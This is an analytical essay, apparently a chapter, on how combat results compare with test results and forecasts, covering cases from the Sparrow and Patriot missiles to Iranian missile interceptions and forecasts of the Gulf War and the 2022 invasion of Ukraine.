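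Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes between countries ended. They then used machine learning on the same underlying data, combining several models that could weight the components unequally and find more complicated relationships between them. The resulting score estimates each side's chance of winning a dispute and predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did.

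A tenfold increase in a very small improvement can still be modest. If the ratio removed 1 per cent of the error left by guessing, a score ten times better would still leave 90 per cent of it. But Carroll and Kenkel used no new kinds of data, so their gain shows that part of the problem was the formula. The data contain nothing about plans, terrain, leadership or how much each side cares about the dispute.

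We should also expect poor predictions because a government that can see it would lose will often give way before a dispute turns military, so the record includes fewer of the mismatches that would be easiest to predict. Many recorded disputes also consist of threats or shows of force and end without a winner. The finding is therefore strong evidence against using the ratio to predict who will win a dispute, but weaker evidence that steel and population don't matter in a long war, where countries have time to turn them into weapons and soldiers.

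Williams thinks the choice between such measures seldom changes a study's conclusions much, because the measures are strongly correlated. Carroll and Kenkel substituted their score into 18 earlier studies and found that it usually improved the fit. In another study, it overturned the original conclusion. The choice matters more to a military planner than to most researchers, because the planner needs a forecast for one pair of countries and cannot rely on errors averaging out.

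### Lessons from other countries' wars

Foreign armies watched the Spanish Civil War as a trial of new weapons. Soviet tanks fighting for the Republic repeatedly outran their infantry and suffered heavy losses to anti-tank guns. Soviet officers cited this experience when the Red Army broke up its large tank corps in late 1939. After Germany defeated France with massed tanks in 1940, the Red Army began to form such corps again, and it was still doing so when Germany invaded in June 1941. The experience in Spain was good evidence about a few dozen tanks whose crews had few radios and often shared no language with the infantry, but not about hundreds of tanks with radios, motorised infantry and air support, which nobody had used together in Spain.

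The British misread reports about bombing from the Spanish Civil War. They took the figure of 72 casualties per ton from the worst raids on Barcelona, and accepted a report that delayed-action bombs "presented no problems", which Titmuss calls too optimistic. German air planners, by contrast, became less confident that bombing cities could win a war. British psychiatrists expected up to three psychiatric casualties for every physical one, but Titmuss records that in May 1939 Professor Mira, a psychiatrist from Barcelona, told the Ministry of Health that acute mental illness had not increased markedly in the city. In *ARP* (1938), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had served on a Cabinet committee on air defence, wrote that witnessing raids in Spain had largely changed his views.

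In October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal with portable guided missiles and rocket-propelled grenades. Israeli tanks counterattacked with little infantry or artillery support and suffered heavy losses, and some foreign commentators concluded that the tank was finished. On 14 October Egyptian tanks advanced into the Sinai against prepared Israeli positions. Egypt lost more than 200 tanks that day, many of them to Israeli tanks.

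The Israelis and the Egyptians had different equipment and training, but both lost heavily when their tanks attacked an alert defender without enough support. The danger of an unsupported attack is therefore a more general lesson than the superiority of the missile. The Israelis also adapted within days by using artillery and machine guns against the missile crews, who had to guide each missile to its target. They then crossed the canal with tanks.

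In the 1973 war, Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in under three weeks, most of them to ground-based missiles and guns, and some observers concluded that air defences had overtaken aircraft. In June 1982, Israel destroyed most of Syria's missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley within hours, without losing an aircraft to them. Its air force had spent nine years preparing, with drones to find the radars, decoys to make them switch on, and missiles that homed in on their signals. Israel's losses in 1973 had depended on its entering the war without a countermeasure, so they supported a narrower conclusion than the one those observers drew.

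To judge whether a lesson will carry over, an observer should identify what caused the result and then look for cases where that cause was missing. If tanks lose heavily because they lack infantry, tanks with infantry should do better against the same weapon. The observer also needs to count the times the weapon failed. Reporters in 1973 saw burnt-out tanks but not the missile launches, so they could not tell how many missiles had missed. Even a local lesson may be worth acting on if the same opponents are likely to fight again soon over the same ground, as the Israeli air force assumed after 1973.

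## First combat use compared with earlier tests

After a weapon is first used in combat, analysts can compare its combat results with its own test results instead of relying on the records of other weapons. The comparison is seldom straightforward, because an army under fire can't record results as thoroughly as testers, who count every shot and recover the wreckage, and it often has reasons to report success. A gap between the two sets of results can come from the weapon, its crews, the enemy or the way the results were counted.

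### The Sparrow in Vietnam

The Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, was the main air-to-air weapon of the American F-4 fighter. The US Navy wanted it to destroy Soviet bombers before they came near a carrier. In Vietnam, crews mostly fired it at small, turning MiG fighters at close range. They attempted 612 shots between 1965 and 1973 and scored 56 kills, or 9.2 per cent, according to CSBA. *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005) also counts 56 kills, but from 597 shots, or 9.4 per cent.

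In 1968 the Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why its missiles performed so badly. The resulting *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969) split the Sparrow's performance into stages, like the chain of probabilities for the hypothetical missile.

| Chance that this stage succeeds | New missiles in factory-standard tests | Fleet missiles fired in the United States | Combat |
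|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system and missile both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Missile does not misfire | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew fires correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All stages | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The combat figure is higher than the kill rate partly because some hits did not bring down the target. CSBA counted 97 hits and 56 kills.

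More than half of the decline happened before the missiles were used in combat. The total fell by a factor of about 2.5 between new missiles and fleet missiles fired at home, and by a further factor of 1.8 in combat. Planners would have seen most of the problem in firings by ordinary squadrons, using missiles that had spent months in storage and on aircraft. Tests of new missiles in good condition gave them a figure more than four times too high.

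Repeated catapult launches and carrier landings damaged the Sparrow missile's vacuum tubes and hand-soldered circuits, and sailors handled the missiles like ordinary bombs. The F-4's radar had difficulty picking out a MiG flying low against the ground. In a hard turning fight, the Sparrow's minimum and maximum ranges could be as little as 500 feet apart. Some crews fired their first missile in combat.

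Crew error explains only part of the missile's low kill rate. Crews fired more than a third of their shots in 1965–68 outside the missile's limits. Even if none of those shots could have hit, excluding them raises the kill rate for those years only from about 8 to 12 per cent.

The rules also discouraged crews from using the Sparrow as its designers intended, against targets beyond visual range. F-4 crews could seldom tell a distant MiG from a friendly aircraft, so they usually had to see a target before firing. Higby counts only two kills in the 61 cases where crews did fire at targets they could not see. The sample is small, but it does not support the idea that the missile would have done well if commanders had let crews use it as intended.

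Ault's team made 242 recommendations. The best known led to the Topgun school, where Navy crews practised against aircraft that resembled MiGs, and to ranges with instruments that recorded mock dogfights. Navy F-4s had shot down three MiGs for six losses in the last 13 months of the first bombing campaign. In 1972 and early 1973, Navy fighter squadrons shot down 24 for two losses. The simpler heat-seeking Sidewinder accounted for 23 of those 24 kills, because the Navy's F-4 crews had largely given up on the Sparrow. Better training had improved the force but had not fixed the Sparrow, whose kill rate across both services rose only from 7.9 to 10.7 per cent between the two campaigns, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

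By the 1991 Gulf War, engineers had replaced the Sparrow's vacuum tubes with solid-state electronics. CSBA gives two kill rates for the missile in that war. Logistics records show 88 Sparrows used for 26 kills, or 30 per cent. Counting only the engagements in which an Iraqi aircraft went down gives 26 kills from 42 missiles, or 62 per cent. CSBA prefers the second figure because some of the other 46 missiles may have been damaged or lost on the ground, but that figure leaves out every engagement in which all the missiles missed. Daily reports from the air force command can be used to avoid this problem, since they list 43 Sparrows fired on combat sorties. If those reports are complete for the F-15s, which scored 24 of the kills, the F-15s' kill rate was about 56 per cent.

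The missile had improved, but so had the systems supporting it. F-15 pilots had radar aircraft to warn them and equipment to identify distant targets. Higby also notes that Iraqi pilots took no evasive action when a radar locked on to them. In January 1999, American fighters fired six radar-guided missiles of three types, including three Sparrows, at two Iraqi MiG-25s, and all six missed.

### Patriot in 1991

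The Patriot began as an anti-aircraft missile. In the 1980s the Army modified it to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well, and the new version, the PAC-2, intercepted all six of its test targets. Six successes in six tests put the 95 per cent lower bound on its success rate at 0.61. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 the Army had three PAC-2s, but it had 480 by January.

Iraq fired 81 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to Hildreth's (1992) review for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. American officials first reported near-perfect results for the Patriot, but the figures fell as people asked for the evidence. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* later compared the first reports with the Army's revised claims.

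| Date | Claim or finding | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | 33 of 33 (General Schwarzkopf), 41 of 42 (President Bush) | Scuds stopped |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel (Army) | "Successful" engagements |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel (Army) | Scuds hit, though not necessarily destroyed |
| April 1992 | 25% (Army) | Warheads destroyed, with high confidence |
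| September 1992 | 9% (GAO) | Engagements with strong evidence of a kill |

Part of the fall came from changes in what the Army counted. Its definitions included a "mission kill", in which a Patriot diverted a Scud and the Scud did no significant damage in the defended area. This may be a success for the people below, even if the warhead was not destroyed.

The main source of error was the Scud itself, which Iraqi engineers had modified so badly that it broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The warhead then corkscrewed down among pieces of tank and fuselage. The targets in earlier tests had not behaved this way. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots launched went after debris or false targets. A Patriot had to explode within a few metres of the warhead to have a good chance of destroying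 it, but its fuze could go off at up to six times that distance and the computer would still record a "probable kill".

The Army often treated a lack of damage on the ground as proof of a successful interception. Its main damage survey relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and visited sites days or weeks after the impacts. Some units never looked for damage. The committee also noted that some Scuds broke up and landed as duds when nobody had tried to intercept them. The Army would have scored these as kills if a Patriot had been fired at them. Crediting the defence with such failures overstates its success.

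GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined the evidence for the Army's high-confidence claims of Patriot success, which covered 25 per cent of engagements. It found strong evidence for about 9 per cent of engagements, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it. The other 16 per cent had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The 9 per cent includes only successes with strong evidence, so the true rate may have been higher. But luck in the tests cannot explain the gap between test and combat results. If the PAC-2 had destroyed only a quarter of its targets under test conditions, the chance of six successes in a row would have been about one in 4,000.

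#### The argument over the videos

George Lewis and Theodore Postol of MIT studied television footage of the engagements. Postol told Congress that in about 25 attempts, all but two to four Patriots had missed by hundreds of metres. He compared the Patriot warhead to a shotgun because the density of its pellets falls with the square of the distance, so a miss of 100 metres is a hundred times less likely to damage the target than a miss of 10 metres.

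Peter Zimmerman and Charles Zraket, using charts and tapes from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, replied that a Scud moves about 35 metres between video frames. Television would therefore tend to show the explosion behind the target, even after a good intercept. GAO (1992) reported that experts from academia, industry and government thought the videos were an unreliable way to count hits because the image quality was poor and the images lacked depth.

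The frame-rate objection holds for misses of a few tens of metres, but not for a gap of 300 metres, which is more than eight frames of motion. The lack of depth doesn't explain the apparent misses either, because a flat picture makes two objects look closer together than they are, provided the analyst has the scale right. The better objection is that a viewer may mistake debris for the warhead. The videos are therefore good evidence that many Patriots missed what they appeared to be aiming at, but weaker evidence of exactly how many warheads were destroyed.

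Zraket also argued that something must have stopped the Scuds' warheads, because dozens of the missiles had come down in or near inhabited areas without causing devastation. Duds and landings in open ground could partly explain why there was so little damage. According to the Israeli analyst Reuven Pedatzur, Israeli officers, who had better recordings than the television crews, credited Patriot with stopping one warhead and perhaps with two partial successes.

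General Jay Garner replied for the Army that Patriot had been operationally successful, that the Army lacked scientific proof, and that it had collected data as well as it could in a war. The last point is fair, since nobody had put high-speed cameras around Riyadh. Patriot may also have reassured Israelis and helped keep their government out of the war, an effect on the outcome that a kill rate does not measure. In that case, the Army should have claimed that effect instead of a percentage it could not support.

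#### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery there never fired. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, and because a tenth cannot be stored exactly in binary, each count was short by about a ten-millionth of a second. After eight hours the error was under three hundredths of a second. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that the battery had been running for over 100 hours, by which time the clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

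Patriot's designers had expected crews to move and restart the system every few hours. Israeli data had shown a loss of accuracy two weeks before the attack, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after it. The battery never engaged the Scud, so success rates calculated per engagement leave out the deadliest failure of the campaign.

### Slayton on "proven" defences

In *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, Rebecca Slayton uses these failures to challenge an American policy that missile defences should be both "proven" and "adaptable". She argues that software has to fit the equipment, procedures and opponents of a particular place, and that small changes in these can produce errors that earlier use did not reveal. A defence proven in one setting therefore has to be proven again when an army moves it to another.

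She gives three differences between a test and a war. Real targets behave unexpectedly, as the Scuds did. Crews in a war must stay alert for weeks, whereas testers tell them the few hours in which to expect an attack. Wartime airspace is also full of friendly aircraft. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American Hornet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon panel blamed poor identification software, among other things, and found that operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system. Tests against a lone target in closed airspace could not have revealed the danger to friendly aircraft.

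According to the Army, Patriots incapacitated all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended sites in the 2003 Iraq War. Slayton accepts that the newer Patriot may be proven against that set of targets, but says this gives no assurance that it will work against new ones.

Her warning is sound, but calling "proven and adaptive" a contradiction in terms goes too far. If that were strictly true, every combat record would become worthless as soon as the enemy changed anything, and nobody could learn from any war. Confidence can partly carry over from one setting to another, depending on how similar they are and whether testers have checked the differences that matter. The wars with Iran were a large test of how much carries over.

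### Missile defence in the Iran wars

Israel's defence ministry announced on 1 July 2025 that Israeli defences had intercepted 86 per cent of the ballistic missiles Iran launched in the war that June (Binnie, *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*). The ministry attributed this partly to recent upgrades to its Arrow interceptors. It also promotes Israeli arms exports, so it had an interest in reporting a high figure.

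Outsiders can roughly check the ministry's claim. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* estimates that Iran fired about 500 missiles and that analysts have identified only 50 to 60 impacts, so 88 to 90 per cent failed to hit Israel, which is consistent with the claim. But some of those missiles would have failed even without the defences, so any estimate of how well the defences worked depends on how reliable Iranian missiles are.

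#### How often Iranian missiles fail

After Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, American officials said that about half of its ballistic missiles had failed. Many commentators then applied this rate to later attacks. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* argues that the failure rate in the October 2024 attack was about 10 per cent. Iran and the United States both put the number launched at about 200, while Israel counted about 180. According to the article, the counts differ because American satellites detected every launch, whereas Israeli radars detected only the missiles that survived their first minutes. The researchers also found videos of 45 or 46 launches, four of which failed.

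The two methods agree, though neither is precise. Both official totals are round numbers, and Israel later said "more than 180". Four failures in 46 launches are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 to 21 per cent, and the videos stop before some of the engines burned out. The improvement is plausible because Iran used many old liquid-fuelled missiles in April and more modern solid-fuelled ones in October.

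The defenders' interception rate depends on how many missiles failed on their own. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles and nine hit. If none of the missiles failed, Israel and its allies stopped over 92 per cent. If half failed, the defenders faced only 60 and stopped 85 per cent. In October, 44 or 45 of about 180 arriving missiles got through, so the defenders stopped about 75 per cent.

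If the 10 per cent failure rate also applied in June 2025, 50 of the 500 missiles would have failed and about 55 hit, leaving 395 intercepted. That is 79 per cent of the missiles launched but 88 per cent of those that arrived. The ministry's 86 per cent is closer to the second figure, which suggests that by "launched" it meant "detected by Israeli radar", as it apparently did the previous October. The figures leave out missiles that fell unnoticed on empty ground, and Israel's censors restricted reports of where missiles landed.

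The number of interceptors fired is another check. American officials told The Wall Street Journal that their forces had used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 of the Navy's SM-3s. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates from videos, with low confidence, that Israel fired up to 131 Arrow 3s. Scaling up its count of Arrow 2s in the same way adds about 35. The total is around 400, but intercepting 86 per cent of 500 missiles would require 430 interceptions. Either Israel fired many more interceptors than the videos suggest, including those from its lower-tier David's Sling system, or the figure of 430 is too high.

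Even with these doubts, the June 2025 results are much better than those of 1991. Israeli air strikes contributed to them, as well as the interceptors. Aircraft were destroying launchers and blocking the tunnels where Iran kept its missiles, so no salvo in that war was as large as the one in October 2024. That earlier attack concentrated on a few targets, and 32 missiles got through at Nevatim airbase. Because the June 2025 interception rate was achieved against small, poorly coordinated salvos, it is a poor guide to performance against a large, coordinated one.

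#### The 2026 claims

Iran launched about 650 ballistic missiles at Israel between 28 February and 8 April 2026, according to the Israeli military. The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) quotes the analyst Federico Borsari, who took an interception rate of about 92 per cent from the military's statements up to 27 March. In the same statements, the military reported nine hits by single warheads and 30 cases involving cluster warheads. If those 39 cases are the remaining 8 per cent, the rate covers about 490 missiles. Borsari called the data fragmentary and ruled out a high-confidence assessment.

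About half of the 650 missiles carried cluster warheads, which make it less clear what counts as an interception. If the warhead opens at high altitude before an interceptor arrives, the defenders may destroy the missile while dozens of bomblets still fall on a city. The 650 missiles killed 20 people in Israel and four in the West Bank. Shelters and warnings, as well as interceptions, helped keep deaths low for so many missiles.

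*The Eroding Shield*, published by JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, claims that American, Israeli and Arab defences together intercepted over 90 per cent of missiles and drones. This combined rate is hard to use because it mainly reflects drones. Iran launched over 2,000 drones and about 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. If the defenders had stopped 93 per cent of those drones and only 80 per cent of the missiles, the combined rate would still have been 90 per cent.

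The Gulf states' numbers have other gaps. Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports interception rates of 80 to 90 per cent for some of these states. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published only the number of interceptions, which is not enough to calculate a rate. The United Arab Emirates stopped publishing interceptions on 9 March and gave only detections. It is also unclear whether the governments included targets that American forces shot down. If two countries counted the same interception, adding their figures would overstate the total.

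Modern interceptors can almost certainly hit ballistic missiles in combat. Tom Karako, a missile-defence analyst at CSIS, said that recent events had ended the old doubts about hitting "a bullet with a bullet". The evidence for this is strong, since Iran could hardly have fired so many missiles at cities and bases with so little effect otherwise, but the evidence for any particular interception rate is much weaker.

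#### Interceptors and radars

A high interception rate is of little use once the interceptors run out. In June 2025 the United States fired 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of all it had bought since 2010, at up to $12.7 million each. The Pentagon planned to buy only 37 more in fiscal year 2026. In the 2026 war, reports emerged in late March that Israel was saving its Arrows and relying more on David's Sling, which cannot intercept missiles above the atmosphere. After that year's first ceasefire broke down, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the American stock at about 250 THAAD interceptors and fewer than 1,000 Patriots. At the June 2025 rate of fire, 250 THAAD interceptors would last about 20 days.

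Iran also attacked the radars that guide the interceptors. In Breaking Defense's *Iran's targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a 'big freaking deal'* (2026), Karako complained that analysts had warned of such attacks for years but the United States had paid too little attention. THAAD's perfect test record gave no evidence of how it would handle them, because its test targets did not include missiles or drones aimed at its own radar. Losing one radar can also disable every interceptor in the battery at once, which makes it a common-cause failure.

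Planners need to know what salvo size and duration an interception rate applies to. A defence that stops 90 per cent for two weeks and 50 per cent afterwards may be worse than one that stops 80 per cent for two months.

### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

The failures of 1991 were present on the first day of combat, but the Excalibur shell worked well in Ukraine until the Russians learned to jam it. Daniel Patt, an American defence analyst, told Congress in March 2024 that the shell's hit rate had fallen from 70 per cent to 6 per cent within six weeks. The confidential Ukrainian assessments show a similar fall over a longer period, though both accounts may be based on the same reports.

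The satellites' signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby jammer can drown them out. The weapon then has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, whose errors grow with time. The US Air Force gives the accuracy of the JDAM bomb as 5 metres with satellite signals and 30 metres without, meaning that half of the bombs should land within that distance of the target. If the target is a small bunker that a bomb destroys only if it lands within 10 metres, Washburn's formula gives a kill probability of 0.94 with the signals and 0.07 without them.

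The bomb has met its specification in both cases. The same jamming would matter much less against a large building or troops in the open, so a hit rate from Ukraine applies only to similar targets. It also applies only to the month in which it was measured, because both sides kept changing their equipment.

A weapon's performance can also depend on how it is launched. The small GBU-39 bomb did well when aircraft dropped it. In April 2024 William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said that a ground-launched version of an air-dropped weapon had failed in Ukraine. He did not name it, but press reports identified it as the GBU-39 mounted on a rocket. He blamed jamming, dirt and the tactics needed for a new launcher, and added that soldiers will try a weapon about three times before throwing it aside. That is sensible under fire, but three shots are too few to measure how well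 a weapon works, since one that hits 30 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of missing with all three.

### The India-Pakistan air fighting of May 2025

On the night of 6–7 May 2025, Indian aircraft attacked targets in Pakistan, and Pakistani fighters fired back from their own side of the border. Pakistan said its J-10C fighters and their PL-15 radar-guided missiles, both made in China, had shot down several Indian aircraft, including three French-made Rafales. American officials told Reuters that J-10s had brought down at least two Indian aircraft, including at least one Rafale. India's chief of defence staff later admitted losses without giving a number. The head of the French air force said he had seen evidence of three losses: a Rafale, a Sukhoi and a Mirage 2000.

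Neither the J-10C nor the PL-15 had a known combat record, and China publishes few test results. The fighting gave good evidence that the missile can destroy a modern fighter at long range when Pakistani crews use it with their own radar aircraft and data links. It gave almost no evidence of how often the missile succeeds, because nobody outside Pakistan knows how many its pilots fired. Three kills from ten missiles would be about as good as the Sparrow's lower figure for 1991, while three from 30 would be about as bad as the Sparrow in Vietnam. Indians found one PL-15 largely intact in a field in Punjab, so at least one missed.

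The opponent's expectations also mattered. Reuters reported that Indian pilots thought they were out of range because Indian intelligence put the PL-15's range at about 150 kilometres. Pakistani officials said the fatal shot came from around 200 kilometres. An Indian defence attaché said that political orders had also kept the air force from attacking Pakistani air defences that first night. India could correct both problems, and within days it had changed its tactics and was hitting Pakistani airbases with missiles that Pakistan's Chinese-made air defences largely failed to stop. India later claimed to have shot down at least five Pakistani fighters, which Pakistan denies.

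The outcome that night depended on both forces as a whole and on the unusual rules they fought under, and nobody knows how much the Rafale was to blame. Buyers and rivals still drew conclusions about Chinese and French equipment within hours of the first reports. For a war over Taiwan, the most useful finding is that published ranges for the PL-15 missile may be too low. We can only guess how well Chinese pilots would use it against an enemy who now expects it.

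### The Precision Strike Missile and the label "combat-proven"

In March 2026 US Central Command announced that the Army had fired its new Precision Strike Missile at targets in Iran. DefenseScoop's *Precision Strike Missile, made possible by Trump's treaty withdrawal, has combat debut* describes it as a satellite-guided ballistic missile with a range of at least 500 kilometres. The command released a video of a launch and said the missile gave it "an unrivaled deep strike capability", but did not disclose the targets.

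The video shows that soldiers in the field could launch the missile from a standard truck-mounted launcher. That has some value, since the Army cancelled several Dark Eagle launches before it managed to launch one. The video does not show where the missile landed, whether anyone tried to jam it, or what it did to the target.

A report of a hit would have been weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose the Army fired ten missiles and would publicise any success. If each missile had a 90 per cent chance of working, at least one hit would be almost certain, but even if each had only a 30 per cent chance, the probability of at least one hit would be 97 per cent. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider needs to know how many missiles were fired and how many failed. The people who have these figures have good reasons to keep them from Iran and China, but weaker reasons to keep them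 from Congress.

Manufacturers can call a weapon "combat-proven" after a debut like this because there is no agreed standard for what it must have done to qualify. The label also tends to attach to a family name, even when the weapons that share the name work differently. The Patriot missile used in 1991 exploded near its target, whereas the PAC-3, the newest type in the batteries sent to Iraq in 2003, destroys a missile by colliding with it. Each missile's combat record is therefore poor evidence of how well the other works, which matters to an army that still has the older type.

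## Forecasts of whole wars compared with what happened

A forecast of a whole war can be wrong even if every estimate of the weapons is right, because the outcome also depends on the plans, the skill of the troops and how long each side will keep fighting. In the 1991 Gulf War, the stronger US-led coalition won with far fewer casualties than almost anyone had expected. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it looked like the stronger side but failed to win quickly.

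### The Gulf War

In the autumn of 1990, Americans argued over how many of their troops would die driving Iraq out of Kuwait. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* collects the main forecasts. In the table, "casualties" means dead and wounded together.

| Forecaster | Date | Method | Forecast for American forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, as reported | September 1990 | Computer models, according to the press | 20,000 to 30,000 casualties |
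| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | Casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000 casualties, 1,000 of them dead; 10,000 at worst |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | December 1990 | Combat model | 3,000 to 16,000 casualties, with 1,049 to 4,136 dead |
| Medical staff of US Central Command, as reported | December 1990 | Not reported | 20,000 casualties, 7,000 of them dead |
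| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | January 1991 | Judgement of the two armies' quality | Fewer than 1,000 dead |
| Army Personnel Command | Mid-February 1991 | Not reported | 20,000 casualties in the first five days |

The 1991 Gulf War killed 240 of the 795,000 Coalition troops, or about one in 3,300, including 148 of the 540,000 Americans. Biddle, whose sources included congressional hearings and press reports, found that the best published forecast of losses was three times too high and the next best six times. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high. Trevor Dupuy gave a Senate committee a forecast from his own combat model in December 1990. Biddle's finding implies that it was at least three times too high.

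Part of the official error came from a change of plan. The early estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and the Marines. Partly because it expected heavy casualties from such an attack, the Bush administration approved a flanking attack with two corps instead. A forecast may be more useful, though less accurate, if it leads a government to change its plan. But the change can't explain the Personnel Command's figure in February, which came long after the government had adopted the new plan and four weeks into the bombing of the Iraqis. Staff who order replacements and hospital beds have a reason to guess high, as British planners did in the 1930s.

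Past wars were little help in forecasting American deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, because none was close enough to it. Even a forecaster who relied only on Israel's victory in the Six-Day War, the most encouraging of Posen's precedents, would have predicted more than 1,600 deaths among 540,000 Americans. Israel's loss rate in 1967 was more than ten times the Coalition's in 1991.

Mearsheimer came closest, and newspapers said so at the time. His reasoning was partly right. He saw that the Coalition's troops were much better than Iraq's and expected the ground war to last a week or less, but he also expected tanks to break through the heart of the Iraqi defences and, like everyone else, did not foresee six weeks of bombing. His figure was an upper limit, so it would have been correct whether there were five deaths or 950. Posen's and Epstein's lowest figures were only just above that limit, so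 the three forecasts were closer to each other than their later reputations suggest.

The table has only one qualitative forecast, and some forecast had to come closest, so the result is weak evidence that judgement beats models in general. It is better evidence that a forecaster who ignores a large difference in skill will go badly wrong, which fits Biddle's explanation of 73 Easting.

### Ukraine in 2022

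Before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, many published forecasts gave Ukraine's army days or weeks.

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2021 | CSIS | Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours" |
| 9 December 2021 | Analyst in *The New York Times* | Russia could devastate Ukraine's forces in the east within 30 to 40 minutes |
| 30 December 2021 | Analyst in the *Financial Times* | Russia could overrun Ukraine's army in weeks |
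| 29 January 2022 | *The Economist* | Russia could reach Kyiv perhaps as easily as the Americans reached Baghdad in 2003 |
| Early February 2022 | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as reported | Kyiv could fall in 72 hours |
| 10 February 2022 | Analyst on NBC News | The conflict could be "basically over in a day or so" |

The Russians retreated from Kyiv a few weeks after invading Ukraine in February 2022, and later that year from most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. In May 2022 Senator Angus King reminded the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, that officials had told senators Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Berrier replied that his agency had been focused on the Russian forces.

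The Russian government, which should have known its own army best, made much the same mistake. *Dysfunctional Warfare* (Johnson, 2022) describes a victory announcement that a Russian state news agency published by accident, which suggests that Putin meant to secure Kyiv in two days. Better access to Russian secrets might therefore have made Western forecasts worse.

In a September 2024 CSIS report, *The Russia-Ukraine War*, the historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien called this a failure well beyond normal error. They built a database of 181 articles and reports, and they say that 10 to 20 analysts dominated the public discussion and cited one another. These analysts wrote at length about Russia's new aircraft, missiles, electronic warfare and experience in Syria. They said little about Russian supply and almost nothing about corruption in the Russian army, although they often mentioned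 corruption in Ukraine.

Analysts had also barely studied Ukraine. Cohen and O'Brien found fewer than five major think-tank reports that considered a war from the Ukrainian side, all from the last weeks or months before the war began. Yet Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years and had doubled its number of artillery battalions by 2019. British advisers who trained Ukrainian troops did report on them, but Hew Strachan says Britain filed these reports as diplomacy and did not use them to judge how ready Ukraine was (foreword reprinted in NIPP's *Documentation 4.4*, 2024).

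In one respect analysts relied on the wrong numbers, though critics often say that they relied on numbers too much. They compared Russia's 900,000 or so active troops with Ukraine's 209,000, a ratio of 4.3 to one, but Russia had gathered only about 175,000 on the border, a ratio of 0.84 to one. Neither ratio is enough for a forecast, because Russia also had far more aircraft and could choose where to attack. But Strachan points out that 175,000 troops were too few for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, which anyone could have worked out beforehand.

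### The specialists' reply

Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian military, rejects much of this charge in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023). She argues that politicians and pundits, more than specialists, created the image of an unbeatable Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014. The Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger. Others reported poor supply and morale among Russian troops in the Donbas, and just before the invasion some specialists expected it to bring Russia extremely heavy losses or even to be beyond its abilities.

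Some analysts who saw these weaknesses made the different mistake of underestimating the chance of war, because they understood how difficult it would be. The Institute for the Study of War held until January 2022 that a full invasion was unlikely, because Russia's leaders would see that it would do Russia too much harm.

Dougherty defends the analysts by arguing that Russia's plan broke with its own doctrine. *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (2022) supports him on one point, which is that Russian theorists had a concept for the opening phase of a war, but planners probably did not use it because they did not expect this "special military operation" to count as a war. Cohen and O'Brien answer that a better plan would not have fixed the army's supply problems or its habit of exposing armoured columns to ambush. They found no sign that the general staff had objected to the plan.

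Both arguments have some force, but they matter for different decisions. A government judging whether Kyiv would survive needed to forecast the war Russia would fight, including its leaders' mistakes. For planning the following year, it needed to know how the same army would do with a better plan. Treating the retreat from Kyiv as a measure of everything Russia could do would have led it to underestimate that army.

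Analysts also overestimate opponents partly on purpose. Dougherty explains that American analysts assume a competent enemy in their wargames and models because underrating an enemy can lead to catastrophe, while overrating one wastes money. This is sensible when deciding what to buy, but it can mislead a government deciding whether to arm a threatened country. Cohen and O'Brien say that pessimism about Ukraine kept it from getting weapons it needed. Renz thinks this is possible but hard to verify. In both 1991 and 2022, American analysts overrated the army their own government was worried about, so this habit may explain part of both errors.

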